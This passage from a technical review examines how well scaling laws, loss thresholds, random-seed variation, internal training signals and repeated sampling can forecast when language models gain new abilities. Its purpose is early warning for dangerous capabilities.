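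On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Dividing that probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which is necessary before comparing them, reduced the share to about 40 percent. Converting the result to a Brier score made little difference, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

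Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises its probability for the correct answer from 2 to 4 percent, while its probability for the only wrong option rises from 1 to 6 percent. Its loss on the correct answer has improved, but it now chooses the wrong option, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.11 to 0.36. Forecasting the score requires predicting the probabilities of specific wrong answers, which the usual scaling laws don't do.

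Other researchers have found jumps that remain under a continuous metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports such jumps on MMLU under the Brier score, using checkpoints saved during training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

### Choosing the metric in advance

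CSET observes that researchers developed the smooth metrics only after they had seen the jumps. This seriously limits the metrics' use for early warning, because a researcher who already has the results can try several metrics and keep the one that gives a smooth curve. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argues that the abilities remain unpredictable because the Stanford paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

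Wei adds that for many tasks, exact match measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 plus 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He accepts that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Harmful tasks may or may not also be all-or-nothing, and this may vary by kind of harm.

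As a rough illustration, suppose a forecaster had fitted the p^L formula, with a power-law loss, to GPT-3's three-digit addition scores at 6 billion parameters (1 percent, according to the survey) and 13 billion (8 percent). The forecast for the largest model would have been about 72 percent, and its actual score was 80 percent. The forecaster would not need to know the length of the answer, because it cancels out.

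That forecast is impressively close, and much better than assuming that an 8 percent score will stay low. But it was made in hindsight, on a task that suits the formula unusually well. It is also sensitive to the smallest score. If the 6-billion-parameter model had scored 2 percent instead of 1, the same method would have given 56 percent.

Dangerous tasks are harder to break into parts than sums are. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak compares an ability to clearing a one-meter hurdle. An athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The steady improvement is visible only if someone knows to measure height. Barak points out that many real tasks require success at several steps, and that people may not know how to divide a task into simpler, predictable steps before they have solved it. A developer could score a sum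 digit by digit, but a plan to make a biological weapon has no equally obvious unit to score.

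## Training runs that link pretraining loss to task scores

Developers record pretraining loss throughout every training run, and they can do so without knowing how to divide a task into steps. If a model's loss determined its task scores, developers could predict a larger model's scores by forecasting its loss. To test this, researchers need models of many sizes trained on the same text, but published scaling curves rarely include such models.

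Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained more than 30 language models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that pretraining loss predicts task scores well, but on some tests scores do not improve until loss falls below a threshold.

### Models with equal loss

All the models used the same corpus (four parts English to one part Chinese), tokenizer and architecture. The three main ones had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each was trained on 2.5 or 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets, which covered six kinds of task in each language.

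When the researchers plotted score against loss, the three models fell on one curve for each dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, models of different sizes with a loss near 2.0 had indistinguishable scores. The models fell on separate curves for most tasks when they plotted the same scores against training compute. A smaller model trained for longer can reach the same loss as a larger one, and it then scores about as well.

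Checkpoints from the middle of a run may not be typical of finished models, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each to the end of its own learning-rate schedule. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their results also largely fell on shared curves.

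Models that learn from the same text apparently acquire skills in much the same order, which would explain why models with the same loss get similar scores on each task. Loss alone doesn't guarantee this, because it is an average over the whole corpus, and two models could have the same loss while one was better at arithmetic and the other at history. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same regularity in models of 14 to 600 million parameters. Some were trained on the same text several times and others on paraphrases of it, but on every task all the runs fell on a single curve relating loss to score.

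Du and colleagues also checked published results for two other model families, Meta's LLaMA and the open Pythia models. Apart from the early part of one LLaMA run, models with equal loss again had similar scores. They could not confirm the thresholds with either family, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on the relevant tests and Meta had not published LLaMA's mid-training scores on them.

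### Scores that stay at chance until loss reaches 2.2

On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed gradually. The bend in the curve is called its elbow, and the loss at which it occurs is the task's loss threshold.

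Du and colleagues propose redefining emergence on this basis. An ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If η is the loss threshold, and loss follows a scaling law in the number of parameters N with the amount of data held fixed, the ability appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here L∞ is the floor of the loss, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. A jump at a certain model size, like those Wei and colleagues catalogued, could therefore occur because models of that size reach a loss threshold. The formula also explains why an ability doesn't always appear at the same model size, since more training data lowers the loss at every size.

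The researchers suspect that the four tests on which scores rose late are harder. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain why MMLU scores stayed flat at first, because RACE, a reading test, has the same format and its scores rose from the start. MMLU requires knowledge from high school, university and professional exams, whereas RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on the four late tests. A developer with only those models would have had orderly curves for eight tasks and no sign in the scores that the other four were about to improve. The three main models did show the elbow, but their scores rose quickly. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took 20 days, so its scores went from chance to their final level in less than three weeks. Testing at every checkpoint would have caught the rise early, but at most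 a couple of weeks before the scores reached their final level.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The elbow appeared with both, so all-or-nothing grading of each question cannot fully explain it.

Du and colleagues argue that the Brier score improved before the elbow because the models became less overconfident in their guesses, not because they were making the hidden progress that critics of emergence had described. Their version of the score adds up the squared gaps between the predicted and correct values for all four options. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that always gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Before the elbow, the score was only falling towards 0.75. The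 same objection applies to the 2023 "mirage" paper, which used Brier scores to smooth away jumps on a few BIG-Bench tasks. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest model there did better than uniform guessing, assuming that the paper's scores were divided by the number of options.

This is a good reply for multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't settle the question for GSM8K. The researchers scored GSM8K only by exact match, which tends to hide early progress on long answers, and this could explain some or all of its flat stretch.

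### Probability on the wrong options

Pretraining loss can fall for a long time while a multiple-choice score stays flat. One proposed cause is the probability that models give to wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 study that this probability makes such scores hard to forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, as Wei and colleagues had seen in LaMDA. This may be because a model first learns what sort of answer fits. A model that has learned that the answer to a question is a chemical element will raise the probability of every element among the options, so its loss on the right answer will fall. Its accuracy will improve only once it can tell which element is right. A long stretch of this kind of learning would keep a score at chance, which could explain the elbow at 2.2, although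 Schaeffer and colleagues were explaining unpredictability in general.

A longer test does not solve the problem. For a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. This variation doesn't cancel out over many questions, because each question's score depends on whether any single wrong option gets more probability than the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option of every question, but leave open whether anyone could extrapolate these trends accurately. A test of 1,000 questions with four options each would need 3,000 additional curves.

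The explanation applies only to multiple-choice tests. GSM8K has no answer choices, so something else must have kept its scores flat until the loss fell to about the same level.

### Averages and single tasks

The most impressive forecasts from loss concern average scores. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models on three bodies of web text. They first fitted a scaling law for loss, then related loss L to the share of questions a model gets wrong:

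error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

The constant ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, while k and γ set how fast errors decline as loss falls. The researchers chained the two fits to predict the scores of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used a twentieth of its compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier models, compute takes about 22 months to grow 20-fold. The table shows how far the forecasts missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.

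| Training text | ARC-Easy (science) | LAMBADA (missing words) | OpenBook QA (science) | HellaSwag (common sense) | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 3% |

If a model actually answered 30 percent of HellaSwag questions incorrectly, a relative error of 80 percent in the forecast of that rate would amount to 24 percentage points. Averaging across tasks hides such errors because forecasts that are too high offset others that are too low. The average is enough for a developer who wants a generally better model, but someone worried about one dangerous ability needs the forecast for that ability.

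The accuracy of the average also depended on one experiment, a model with 1.4 billion parameters that used about nine-tenths of the compute behind the forecast. Without it, the forecast error on RedPajama rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent. The remaining experiments used about 1/240 of the target's compute, which would have given more than three years of lead time, but with this larger error.

Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which a model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 percentage points. They did this to measure signal rather than noise, and they report that adding tasks with scores near chance does not invalidate the result. But the main forecast leaves out tests like MMLU, on which small models score near chance, and a warning would be most useful for those tests.

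Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined each of the 46 tasks in the same data. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or rose sharply along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate from its early part. Commonsense QA, one of the 17 selected tasks, was among those that changed direction.

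The figure of 39 percent probably understates how many tasks are predictable in principle. If every model in a study scores at chance, the plot will show no trend, even if larger models would improve. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' models but not in a second group, because the second group's losses covered too narrow a range. A forecaster who has only the smaller models still cannot tell whether a task will soon improve or never will.

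### How much depends on the text

The regularity Du and colleagues found seems to depend on keeping the training text fixed, as they did. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on others, including text from tests. They found that the training data determined the relationship. Model size, the tokenizer and even switching from transformers to Mamba, a quite different architecture, generally made little difference.

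To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure their loss on the same held-out text, and Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of text can reverse the result. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when the held-out text came from C4, but later when it was computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve with one held-out text and different curves with the other.

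Small changes to a test can have a similar effect. Scores on Commonsense QA changed direction in one group of models and improved steadily in another, in studies that used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options.

The loss threshold of 2.2 is therefore specific to one corpus and one tokenizer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text, adjusted for vocabulary size. That would put the models on one scale, but the task scores of models trained on different text could still start to improve at different losses.

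Some researchers doubt the link even when the data are the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Du and colleagues had already replied that this study concerned models fine-tuned for a task, and that its theory covers only models near the lowest loss they could reach, while large language models usually stop well short of that. The reply is reasonable for the models Du and colleagues tested, but it also means that their curves describe models straight out of pretraining. Developers release models only after substantial further training, often including reinforcement learning.

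### Forecasts that skip the loss

A forecast that goes from compute to loss and then from loss to score can go wrong twice. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that these errors compound and that researchers do better to fit scores to compute directly. Their formula, for models with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, is

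−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as 0, and C is training compute. The Apple team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the lower-compute runs and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K. Forecasts that first predicted the loss and then used it to predict scores had errors about three times as large, even though they often fitted the lower-compute runs better.

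The formula has no threshold, but its scores can appear to have one. If α is 0.3, for example, a model that scores 0.01 percent would score 1 percent with ten times the compute, then 10, 31 and 56 percent with successive further tenfold increases. On a short test, the first two scores would both look like zero.

The method can give warning only after models already show some of the ability. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that beat chance by at least 5 percentage points, because lower scores were too noisy. They also found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. In the example curve, the 1 percent model would be excluded, and forecasting could begin only once models scored at least 5 percent. From there, extrapolating to 6.7 times the compute would give about 14 months of warning if compute grew fivefold a year. That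 would be useful for an ability that is harmless at 5 percent and dangerous at 50.

Direct fits are as sensitive to the training text as loss is. When the Apple team trained similar models on C4 alone, which contains little code or mathematics, scores on tests of those subjects stayed at chance. A forecaster using the C4 models would have had no trend to extrapolate, even though models of the same size trained on a richer mixture were already improving.

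In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict task scores instead of choosing a formula. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, it predicts the scores for the rest from the earlier scores and the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to individual tokens of held-out text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, even though the formula had the true future loss as an input.

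The network also gives a range for each forecast. Ranges meant to contain the true score 80 percent of the time did so 78 percent of the time, and ranges this reliable would help a developer decide how much margin to leave. About nine-tenths of the network's improvement over the S-shaped formula came from using the earlier scores flexibly and a tenth from the token probabilities, so the network mostly extends trends that have already started.

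A low average error is weak evidence that the method can predict a jump. A forecaster who was exactly right on 65 tasks but missed a 50-point jump on a 66th would have an average error of less than 1 point. On MMLU, guessing each subject's average score from earlier runs was off by only 3.9 points, so there was little movement to predict. The lead time is also short, because the forecast concerns a run already in progress. If the run lasts 100 days, the warning comes at most 80 days before the end.

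None of this work has studied abilities very close to the ones that worry people. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that earlier methods had not been tried on demanding reasoning tests, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming.

### What very small models can predict

Small experiments would give the longest lead times if their results held for larger models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that scaling laws for loss extend down to models with 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on one processor. Earlier researchers had found such small models unreliable because, according to the study, they are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size revealed no scaling law, but trying 256 revealed an accurate one, which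 correctly predicted the loss of models about eight times larger than any used to fit it.

Small errors grew as forecasts extended further from the data. Independent samples of small models gave similar predictions near the data but very different estimates of the floor that loss would eventually reach, and forecasts for much larger models depend heavily on that floor.

The paper also accepts that lower loss brings better capabilities as long as the training data stay fixed, even when nobody knows in advance which capabilities will improve. This is enough for a developer choosing between two designs, because the design that reaches each level of loss with less compute will also reach every ability with less compute. It does not help a safety team much, because the team needs to know which ability comes next and at what loss.

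### From a loss threshold to a date

If a safety team knew the threshold, the rest of the calculation would be fairly easy. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that a developer's best model has a loss of 2.3, that the floor is 1.7, and that the loss above that floor falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.15. The table shows how long the developer would take to reach various thresholds if its compute grew fivefold a year.

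| Loss threshold | Increase in compute needed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 1.8 times | 4 months |
| 2.2 | 3.4 times | 9 months |
| 2.1 | 15 times | 20 months |
| 2.0 | 102 times | 34 months |

A developer who believed the threshold was 2.1 and began a year-long safeguards program eight months from now would expect to finish just in time. If the threshold was really 2.2, the ability would begin to appear a month after the work started. An error of 0.1 would leave the safeguards 11 months late, so a rough estimate of the threshold is not enough to schedule the work.

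Du and colleagues located the elbow at a loss of 2.2 by training models past it. They could use loss to place a model on the MMLU curve only once they had the curve. Anyone who later trains a model on the same text can use their number, and could learn from it, for example, that a small and cheap model will soon reach an ability that only a large one has had. The developer of the first model to reach an ability has no such number, so someone has to estimate the elbow from models that still fail the task, either by fine-tuning them on it or by giving them help during the test. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) takes the second approach. Its forecasts of the largest model's score had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard scaling law, and they worked even when the smaller models scored close to zero without hints.

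## Small-model experiments on random variation and hidden progress

A model's parameters start at random values and its training text arrives in a random order, but forecasts based on loss rely on a training recipe producing much the same model every time. The computer generates the starting values and the text order from a number called the random seed, so two runs that differ only in their seed are independent attempts at the same model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a finding that changing one starting value by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as redrawing all of them.

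Scaling curves usually show only one run per size, but researchers can afford to train small models hundreds of times.

### Two clusters of runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add and to count, using 200 seeds for addition and 250 for counting at each model size. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting models were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on producing sequences of 60.

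At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of failed runs and one of successful runs. A curve with one run per size will jump if the run at one size happens to come from the failed cluster and the run at the next size up comes from the successful one. With the same data and settings, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose counting score jumped between neighboring sizes and another whose score rose steadily.

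Across all the addition runs, the change was mostly gradual. The share of runs that scored above 20 percent rose steadily with size, and so did the average score of those runs. The most common score jumped because it moved from the failing cluster to the successful one once successes outnumbered failures. Both sides of the dispute over emergence are therefore partly right about these models. Individual models differ sharply in what they can do, but the size at which a curve jumps depends partly on chance.

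All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which has no cutoff, and the addition runs still formed two groups. The result was less clear for counting, where the failing runs spread out into a broad hump.

The cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly as model size increased. No addition model did well until it had three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the components that let a transformer draw on earlier tokens). At that size some runs did very well, but most still failed. Zhao and colleagues call that size the minimum capacity for the task. A researcher who trained only one model per size would probably have overestimated it.

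Over part of the range of widths, wider counting models were less likely to succeed than narrower ones, even though the successful runs kept getting better. A developer who saw an ability disappear in a larger model could not rule out its return.

### What a single run misses

Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with the ability at a given size. A developer who trains only one model of that size has a 90% chance of getting a model without it. A negative test result would be correct for that model, but it wouldn't show that all models of that size lack the ability.

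| Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that a single run fails | Runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 |

A longer test does not help, because a model in the failing cluster may fail no matter how many questions it gets. The ability could still appear when the developer trains a replacement of the same size, or when a competitor follows a similar recipe. If ten developers each train one such model, the chance that at least one of the models will have the ability is 65 percent.

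Random variation between training runs could also give early warning of an ability. If the ability appears in a tenth of runs at one-hundredth of a planned model's compute, at least one of 29 small models would probably have it, and training all 29 would take 29 percent of the planned model's compute. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, models that small would have been at the frontier almost three years before the planned one. This works only if a model that small has enough capacity for the ability, which nobody has shown for a dangerous ability.

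### Evidence from language models

Zhao and colleagues approximated training a useful language model from scratch hundreds of times, because doing so would have taken too much compute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model with half a billion parameters, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 random resets for each mixture.

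When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the training text, most runs scored close to zero. At 10 percent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every run scored at about the level of random guessing or higher. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had no failing cluster at 10 percent, so it needed fewer examples to succeed reliably.

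A score near zero on a four-option exam is much worse than guessing, so the failing models were not giving valid answers. The clusters mainly separate runs that had relearned the multiple-choice format from runs that had not. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning. Most of the parameters also started out the same in every run. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss on the answers, but loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump, so it probably would not have revealed the two kinds of run.

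Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from scratch, with ten seeds per size. On a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models usually learned the task earlier, but the time varied widely between seeds.

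Within a run of 143,000 steps, the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. To find the cause, the researchers took the checkpoint just before the jump and forced up to 16 of its attention heads to attend to the same earlier tokens as in the checkpoint just after it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model could already do much of the task once its heads attended to the right tokens.

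Input length also mattered. In a separate experiment with artificial patterns, transformers learned a rule easily from short sequences but made no progress in 10,000 training steps on very long ones. Success on a short version of a task might therefore be an early sign of success on the long version, though Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether it predicts this.

Some evidence suggests that variation between runs is modest. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a study of the Pythia models by van der Wal and colleagues found that abilities generally appear at similar stages of training whatever the seed, although a few runs differ substantially. Larger models can still vary when fine-tuned. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in their seed. Two scored about 76 and the third scored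 68.7. Three runs are too few to show whether scores fall into clusters, but the variation was larger than the effect of any change the researchers made to the data or method.

### Progress that the score does not show

A model that fails a test may be close to passing it, and researchers have measured such progress in small networks. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied a task called sparse parity. In one version, a network receives 50 random bits and must determine whether three particular positions contain an odd number of ones, without being told which positions matter. Knowing only two of the three lets it do no better than chance.

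Many kinds of network solved such puzzles, usually after a long period of no visible progress followed by a rapid fall in errors. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but this never happened in a million trials, which suggests that the networks were not searching at random. The seed mattered here too, since the time to success depended heavily on the starting parameters and much less on the order of the examples.

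Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the training signal differs slightly between the positions that matter and the rest. Each step strengthens the right connections a little, long before the answers improve. The largest change in any parameter since the start of training grew while loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on meaningless labels. The researchers also proved, for a simplified network, that on large puzzles almost all of the training time passes before accuracy reaches even 51 percent. In such a case, a measurement inside the network could give much more warning than frequent testing, which would give very little.

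Grokking is a related effect in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new examples right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how this happens in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on 30 percent of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data (epochs).

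The finished network turned each number into an angle, combined the angles using trigonometric identities, and read off the answer. It did this at five rotation speeds, or "key frequencies". Nanda and colleagues could remove those frequencies from the network's outputs at any earlier checkpoint and measure the loss on the training sums. Removing them would have little effect on the loss if the network was still relying on memory, but would raise it if the network had begun to use the trigonometric method.

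| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Loss on training sums without the key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off |

The general method was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before the loss on new sums dropped. The drop came while the network was discarding what it had memorized. In theory, the method's formation is an excellent precursor, since it gives warning for most of the time before the drop.

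But nobody could have used it that way during the run, because the researchers found the five frequencies by studying the finished network. In a variant of the experiment, three runs that differed only in their seed ended with three different sets of frequencies. Someone who knew the network's method in advance could perhaps have watched all the possible frequencies, but for most abilities nobody knows the method. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up on related mathematical tasks, notes that this kind of frequency analysis is specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come. A measure that rises for 8,000 epochs shows that something is happening, but nobody can use it to predict when the score will change without knowing the level at which that happens.

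### Signals that require less knowledge of the task

Some later measures do not require understanding how the network solves its task. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of training examples matters. The procedure updates a network on one batch of examples and then another, repeats this in the opposite order, and compares the resulting parameters. On a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, a sharp rise in the difference preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked. On a task about nested parentheses, it did so in all 15.

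In the slowest runs, the signal came with 90 to 97 percent of the time before the jump still remaining. Such an early signal gives a long lead time but leaves the date of the jump very uncertain. Xu fitted a formula for the lead time, but using it requires the time of the jump, which an observer doesn't know during an unfinished run. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 1.5 million parameters.

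Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal activity spreads across different directions. In all ten runs, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network grokked, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. A formula based on the measure forecast grokking an average of 12,370 steps ahead, give or take about 6,000. But the same fall occurred in simpler networks that never grokked, so the signal can give false alarms. The threshold was 0.655 on another task, and, as with loss thresholds, the researchers had to find it from runs that had already grokked.

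Researchers have also found abrupt changes in small language models. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. At one point in training, its output changed from fragments to recognizable words, and several statistics about its vocabulary shifted together. The loss curves showed nothing unusual. This is fairly weak evidence of a sudden internal change, because a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, and that kind of scoring can produce a jump by itself. Anyone reading the samples would also have noticed the change without the statistics.

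A stronger case for forecasting involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it will come next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before they appear:

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ

B is the number of passages in each training batch, C is the length of each passage, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fitted value of γ is about −0.59, so doubling the passage length reduces the number of updates by about a third. The formula matched the results closely, and a developer could apply it before starting a run. However, the researchers could fit it only because they knew which mechanism to look for and had trained models past the point where it forms.

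### From small models to a frontier run

Nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behavior is retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers usually study a finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. The survey cites cases in language models, including attention patterns that track syntax and appear before a model improves on a grammar test. These cases show that lead time can exist outside artificial puzzles, but they do not help someone watching for an ability that no model has yet had, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

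Even a known mechanism can be hard to track during training. The survey notes that a detector built for one checkpoint works less well on another, because the model's representations shift as it trains. Different components can also take over the same function. A safety team that built a detector for a dangerous skill in this year's model would have to check that it still worked on next year's.

It is also unclear how much grokking resembles the training of large models. Nanda and colleagues observed grokking only when they trained the network many times on a small set of examples. With a constant supply of new examples, the gap between memorizing and generalizing disappeared, although sudden improvements remained. Developers train large models mostly on text that is used once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports a similar delayed shift in language models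 trained on nearly every passage only once, at different times for different groups of data. The study tracks the shift through the routes that data take inside the model, without a test set. That is encouraging for monitoring, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that nobody has shown that the numerical findings about grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

The results on random variation could imply either low or high variation in frontier models. In most of these experiments, larger models acquired a given skill more reliably, so a frontier model should rarely miss an elementary skill by chance. Dangerous abilities could vary more, because they are likely to be near the limit of what the largest models can do, and small models varied most near their own limits. A complicated task might also need several skills. If it needed five, each with an independent 80 percent chance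 of appearing, only about a third of training runs would produce all five.

A developer with enough compute for only one full run could save a checkpoint and continue it several times with different seeds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes similar experiments, in which copies that split early could end up with quite different solutions, while copies that split later tended to reach closely related ones. Late copies would therefore take little extra compute, but their results would probably reflect many of the same chance events as the original run. Early copies would take almost as much compute as training the model again.

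## Predicting an ability from models that still fail the test

Internal signs of a coming ability are more convincing when researchers commit to a forecast before seeing the result. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this with 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seed. Induction heads rely on a simpler component that attends to the previous token. The step at which this component formed predicted when each model would gain the induction ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. The component also formed in all ten models trained on a different artificial language, where it was useful for other reasons, although these models could not acquire the ability. Howe avoided these false alarms by adding a condition based on the mechanism.

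Nobody knows the mechanism of a dangerous ability well enough to predict the ability from it. Forecasters who know only the task can look for rare successes that an ordinary test misses. They can also train a failing model on the task and measure how much training it needs before it succeeds.

### How many attempts reveal a rare success

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail every question on a short test. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. Testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a success.

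| True success rate | Chance of any success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 300,000 |

Repeating each question helps. Suppose a model's average success rate over 100 questions is 0.1 percent. It might solve each question once in a thousand attempts, or it might solve one question a tenth of the time and the others never. With one attempt per question, it would probably score zero in both cases. With 1,000 attempts per question, testers could tell the two cases apart.

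A low success rate may already be dangerous. Someone who makes 1,000 attempts at a task with a 0.1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. This is enough for an attacker who can check each attempt easily, for example by running a program to see if it breaks into a system. A low success rate is much less useful to someone who wants to make a biological weapon and cannot try 1,000 recipes.

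### Sampling until the model succeeds

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes giving harder questions more attempts. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until a fixed number of them pass, usually one or two. If r successes take K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The paper caps K at about 100,000, so the method can detect success rates of around 0.001 percent.

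Estimates based on one success tend to be too high, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the average estimate is about 0.7 percent. Waiting for a second success lowers the average to 0.2 percent. The bias shrinks as the true rate rises, so small models look closer to large ones than they are.

Hu and colleagues then fitted these estimates to a formula:

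success rate = exp(−c × N^−α)

N is the number of parameters, and c and α are fitted constants. The formula follows from the same reasoning as p^L for exact match. It assumes that the loss falls at the same rate on every token and that a good enough model would always succeed.

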